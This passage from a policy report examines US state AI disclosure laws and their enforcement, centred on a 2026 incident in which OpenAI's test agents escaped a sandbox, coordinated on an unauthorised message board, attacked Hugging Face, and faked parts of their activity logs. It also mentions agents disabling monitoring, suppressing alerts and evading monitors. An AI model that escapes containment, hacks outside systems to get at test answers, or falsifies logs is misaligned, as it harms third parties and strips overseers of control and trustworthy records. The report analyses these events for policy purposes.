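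California adopted this design after a more demanding bill failed. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a first offence, it would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Newsom objected that a model's size and cost alone determined whether the bill covered it, and that the bill was not based on enough evidence about what AI systems could do.

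He then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley for a better approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, starts from the fact that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. If the government makes them reveal which risks they found and what they did about them, outsiders can judge whether the precautions were adequate and legislators can regulate later on better evidence. The report also recommends requiring developers to report incidents, letting users report them voluntarily, and allowing officials to revise the thresholds as technology changes.

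According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 was meant to carry out these recommendations and "does not prescribe any particular standards". The safety framework came from the industry, and leading developers were already publishing theirs voluntarily, but the legislature found that some were not doing so consistently or fully enough. SB 53 turned the kind of promise companies had made in Seoul into a legal duty, with a penalty for breaking it.

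This spares a state office with few AI specialists from having to decide what a safe model is, and it lets a developer adopt a better test without waiting for the law to change. Courts may also find it easier to decide whether a company did what it said it would do than whether it behaved reasonably.

The drawback is that precise promises become risky. Suppose one developer's framework rules out releasing a model that raises a novice's success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by more than ten percentage points, while another's promises "appropriate" safeguards. The attorney general could use a single test result to show that the first developer broke its promise, but the second could defend almost any safeguards as appropriate. A lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording to either company, and the law gives her no reason not to. New York counters this slightly by requiring frameworks to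 describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

A developer can also lower its own standard. A company whose framework included a pledge to pause, like the one Anthropic gave up in 2026, could remove the pledge by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days. The justification does not have to convince the public or the state.

A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This rule may be as important as the framework, because it applies to anything a company chooses to say about these risks, including reassurances in the summary at the front of a system card.

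From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California's SB 53 originally included a requirement for independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped it. Developers in Illinois must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish its report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The Illinois act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm could audit a developer with which it has a large commercial partnership, as Accenture has with Anthropic.

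The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act, including whether it followed its own framework. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass. The audit can still be valuable because it lets an outsider compare what the company published with what it knew.

### Federal bills and state law

Congress has not passed a comparable disclosure law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one of the stricter versions, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would make developers of the most advanced models take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release and hand over information on request, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without doing so. Most of that information would go to the government. A House bill from 2023, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would instead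 have had the Federal Trade Commission set rules on what developers must disclose to the public about training data and a model's limitations.

Some federal lawmakers and officials have tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot itself repeal state laws, which remain in force unless Congress, a court or an agency with the necessary authority displaces them. The order's plan for federal legislation would exempt state laws on child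 safety, and this might protect parts of the state chatbot laws.

State laws on frontier models differ little so far, although critics of state regulation complain of a patchwork, a word Levi and colleagues also use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common approach emerging among the three states, and a developer could satisfy all of their incident rules by meeting the shortest deadline. The stronger argument for a federal law is that a stolen model is a national problem, and a federal agency with security clearances may be able to do more about it than a state emergency office.

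The states have already planned for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California may also accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting in place of its own rule, if the federal version is at least roughly as strict. New York has a similar provision but requires copies of the reports. Illinois would let federal rules replace its whole act if they included equivalent audits.

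These provisions could give voluntary federal guidance legal force. If California accepted a guidance document and a developer chose to follow it, the developer would violate state law by failing to meet its terms, even if no federal agency could penalise the company. NIST and two security agencies issued guidance on incidents with AI agents in October 2026, but California could accept it only if the state found it equivalent to SB 53's reporting rule.

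California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to redefine which models and developers SB 53 covers. The law's fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power. The department can only recommend changes, because the final law dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust its scope by regulation. A federal law that overrode state laws without imposing duties of its own would end these reviews and return most frontier disclosure in the United States to the companies' discretion.

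## How AI disclosure laws are enforced and where they fall short

California's SB 53 had been in force for about six months when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's computers. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026 under much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

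### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing.

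On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on more than one of its models, including an unreleased one. OpenAI had been measuring how good the models were at hacking, so it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had also confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

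According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. METR, which investigated later, thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scoring worked. It found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board OpenAI had not authorised and about 700 had joined the attack.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

The attack caused no physical injury and limited financial loss, so only one of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident could apply: a model deceiving its own developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break that definition into three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

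| Condition | Reason to think the attack met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring | METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs | The agents may simply have used every available way to finish the task |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception | The attack began during an evaluation |
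| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without human direction | The harm was far below the statute's thresholds |

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding about the logs makes the statute's deception condition easier to meet. KQED reads the exception for evaluations as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better, because the statute exempts only tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

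Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena think the attack fell far short of the mass injuries or huge losses that the statute describes. The attack arguably made a larger one look more likely, but the statute gives no way to tell when an increase in risk becomes material.

California officials have read SB 53's reporting requirement narrowly. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, about two weeks before METR published its findings on the logs, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report, though a court that took the falsified logs seriously might disagree.

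Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought it was a strong law. By September, when he was running for Congress, he told Mission Local that the attack would have fallen under SB 1047, the tougher bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. He thought the state missed the case because it had settled for SB 53 as a compromise. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, without requiring evidence of deception. But it would still have left the hardest question, which is whether the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

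The lack of a reporting duty did the public little harm in this case. A report to the state would have been due in early August, would have been confidential, and could have been very short. OpenAI had already published more than such a report would have needed to contain, and Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI did. Incidents without a victim willing to speak are a bigger problem. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed, and says that SB 53 did not cover that incident either. The law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta that those companies later made public, and nobody outside the industry can say how many others there have been.

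OpenAI also set limits on its voluntary disclosure. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report was valuable, but it could not show what OpenAI knew before the attack and what it did about it, which a regulator would probably ask first.

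Within weeks, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, and it wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's own controls. These changes would help prevent another attack, but a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to disclose what they find.

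On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes to SB 53 by 16 November, including outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on their safety frameworks, and reports on "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these ideas were in the bill he had vetoed. The agencies could only make recommendations, so any change to the law still required legislation.

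### The Midas Project's allegations

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a private watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group said OpenAI was responsible for resolving any doubt about the law's meaning before the release (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

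The group's September 2026 accusation is easier to check. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it will assign the model to one of three risk tiers, which determines the precautions OpenAI takes.

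OpenAI has since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. None of their system cards gives a tier for any of the four dangers. Instead, OpenAI reported results under its older Preparedness Framework, under which it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The Midas Project says that framework has no assessment of loss of control, the danger that had become most prominent after the attack on Hugging Face.

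OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

This reply leaves open whether OpenAI ever assigned the tiers. If it did and kept them private, the dispute is about whether its system cards adequately summarised the underlying assessments, as SB 53 requires. If it did not, it failed to follow its own framework. OpenAI could argue that the older framework covers the same risks under other names. That is plausible for cyberattacks and weapons, but much less so for loss of control if the Midas Project has described it correctly.

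The Astra card contains relevant evidence, including tests in which the model evaded monitors, but readers don't have OpenAI's judgement of how serious that evidence is and which precautions it required. Anyone with access to OpenAI's files could largely settle the matter by asking for 12 tiers, four for each release.

These allegations come from a private group, not a court or regulator. If a court agreed with them and counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would have to pay at most $3 million.

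### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. Its other claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California law means something that unreasonably harms a community or a considerable number of people.

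Bonta did not bring either claim under SB 53, the law California passed specifically for companies like OpenAI, and the complaint's caption does not cite it. SB 53 could still support the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes to show that a practice was "unlawful".

There are practical reasons for this choice. Bonta could hardly accuse OpenAI of failing to report the attack when the state's own emergency office had said it was not reportable. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exception and requires the state to show only that a statement was likely to deceive people.

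The remedies are broader too. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would cost a defendant $1 million. In a 1973 case about encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person misled.

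According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. Bonta says these statements were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing outsiders' computers. Much will depend on exactly what OpenAI promised, since a claim of "robust" monitoring is harder to prove false than a claim that an environment had no route to the internet.

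The complaint mixes matters that OpenAI has admitted with others that the state will have to prove:

| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI and outside investigators | OpenAI acknowledges it |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state, citing what OpenAI told it | OpenAI's own count, according to the state |
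| OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites | The state | Allegation |
| OpenAI's safety statements misled the public | The state | Allegation |
| OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance | The state | Legal claim on which no court has ruled |

Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a website it should not have might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face.

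OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

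The suit could discourage voluntary disclosure, because Bonta uses some of OpenAI's own admissions against it, such as its October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But he is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly concealed, and a developer that tells a regulator everything should be less exposed to that kind of claim. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that firms do not suffer for finding problems.

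### Why the laws are hard to enforce

Under the narrow definition of an incident, a developer must judge whether its model used deception and whether catastrophic risk rose before it can tell whether it has to report. Investigators often cannot answer those questions without the information that a report would have produced. The Consumer Product Safety Commission avoids this circularity by telling companies to report when in doubt.

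Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose a security failure. A stolen model or a loss of control would qualify even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face easily meets this test. Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrower categories for longer, more demanding reports.

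They also want the laws to focus less on releases, because the most powerful models usually run inside the company first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as in OpenAI's hacking test. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk assessments, but this does not fully solve the problem. A company that assesses little has little to summarise, which gives it a reason to skip assessments. A duty to assess certain risks would remove that reason.

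Rules that companies write for themselves are also harder to enforce because a state lawyer must work out what the company promised and whether the promise applied before determining whether the company kept it. OpenAI had two frameworks, and the Midas Project's case depends on whether work done under one satisfies the other. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking internal policies, but SB 53 makes only the published framework binding.

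Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so California must wait for press reports, whistleblowers or its attorney general's suspicions. Events so far support this. Hugging Face and OpenAI revealed the attack, and a private group compared OpenAI's system cards with the company's framework. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

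Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. As they describe it, the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and on public bodies to verify the claims. They think it was right to begin by collecting evidence, because AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad and late rules may come after serious harm. Some of them helped write the expert report that inspired SB 53, so they are partly judging their own idea.

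But even they say that California needs better evaluators and must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also list basic choices the state faces as it puts the law into practice, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. These choices matter because officials have nothing to verify if a framework is vague.

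California is trying to hire people who can do this work, but it has to compete with the companies it oversees. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists". By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its writers had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another had moved to Anthropic and one of the paper's advisers had moved to OpenAI.

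New York has assigned oversight of its AI disclosure law to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will be able to write more detailed rules, but its powers over developers don't begin until January 2027. Developers will help fund the office, which should make it less dependent on yearly budget decisions than an ordinary agency.

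The European Commission has the strongest powers of these regulators. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine companies that refuse to answer or give misleading answers. It made its first binding requests for information that month. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act also lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. American officials may therefore learn about an American company's model from European authorities.

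Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice weak enforcement. If California's first anonymised total of incidents is zero, readers will not know whether no incidents occurred, whether the legal definition excluded those that did, or whether companies broke the law by not reporting them.

The victims may also hear nothing from the state. The complaint refers to attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information and, according to IBTimes UK, dates the access to the Australian websites to June 2026. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, however long the company had known. Since 2003, California has required companies to notify residents about certain thefts of personal data. Lawmakers could follow that model and require developers to promptly notify any organisation their agents break into, while keeping technical details confidential until the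 organisation has fixed the weakness.

SB 53's penalties are too small to make up for a low chance of getting caught. The state can seek at most $1 million for one violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. If that developer thought it had a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum, it would expect a violation to cost $100,000 on average. Bad publicity could cost much more, but only if someone discovered the violation.

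### Objections to stronger rules

Researchers are still learning how to measure dangerous abilities, and a law that set a test or threshold now might choose the wrong one. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047, and it is a good reason not to ban models based on a single score. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves companies free to experiment because it requires disclosure rather than particular technical measures. But a developer doesn't need a mature science of measurement to report that an agent left its sandbox on a certain date and entered another company's systems.

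The burden on developers is a more serious objection to long reports than to short ones. Staff who are trying to stop an attack should not have to spend the day writing to a regulator. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies send a brief notice first and a fuller account after they have dealt with the incident. They would let developers report less urgent events periodically, which would also reduce the temptation to rush an assessment before a release. A few dozen short notices a year would be a small burden for OpenAI but might be a larger one for the officials who read them, which is why *Trust but Verify* treats sorting the reports as an important problem.

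Any fixed form will also become outdated. A form written in 2023 would probably have had no question about agents that coordinate on a hidden message board. The usual solution is to let a regulator change the questions without a new statute, as New York's office can. California's legislature removed a similar power from SB 53. Governor Newsom's spokeswoman told Mission Local that the law was "designed to be updated", but after the summer's attacks Newsom had to ask for proposals and consider calling a special session of the legislature.

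### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The US Constitution limits what the government can make a company say. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that states can require businesses to include purely factual, uncontroversial information about their services in advertisements, as long as the requirement is not unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a contested subject.

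*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows how a disclosure law can fail that stricter test. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar material. In September 2024, a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give their views on politically controversial categories. In a 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce the requirements.

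Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, under the First Amendment. xAI also invokes the Fifth Amendment, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). California answered that the law does not require developers to disclose trade secrets and compels only "factual and commercial information" (MLex, 2026, *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*).

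The American Bazaar reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Open Markets Institute joined a brief defending the law. The judge's decision is encouraging for supporters of disclosure laws, but it does not settle whether this one is constitutional.

These cases suggest that a disclosure duty is safest when it requires facts. A state can probably require a developer to say which model was involved in an incident, when staff noticed and whether the safeguards were on. Requiring the developer to explain publicly what it considers "harmful manipulation" would be harder to defend, because people disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation and the answer may be political. The facts are also more useful to an investigator.

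### The case for outside audits

An outside auditor could check many of a company's claims without waiting for better measurements. For example, an auditor could use OpenAI's records to check whether it assigned its 12 risk tiers or ran a test it had promised to run. The auditor can also see trade secrets that the company doesn't have to publish. But audits cost money, and an audit that covers only a company's own framework can make a weak framework seem safer than it is.

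Newsom signed two laws in 2026 to register outside evaluators and set standards for them, but neither requires an AI company to use one. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have helped prevent this summer's incidents. This is possible but hard to prove, since the first annual audit might not have been finished by July or might have missed the flaw in the sandbox.

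The investigation that OpenAI allowed is a better argument for compulsory audits. METR and Redwood uncovered facts that the public could not have learned from a short incident notice, but they had to accept OpenAI's limits in exchange for access. Lawmakers could give auditors the right to examine earlier warnings and the company's response to them. With that right, METR and Redwood could have started from the irregular activity in May instead of from 26 June.
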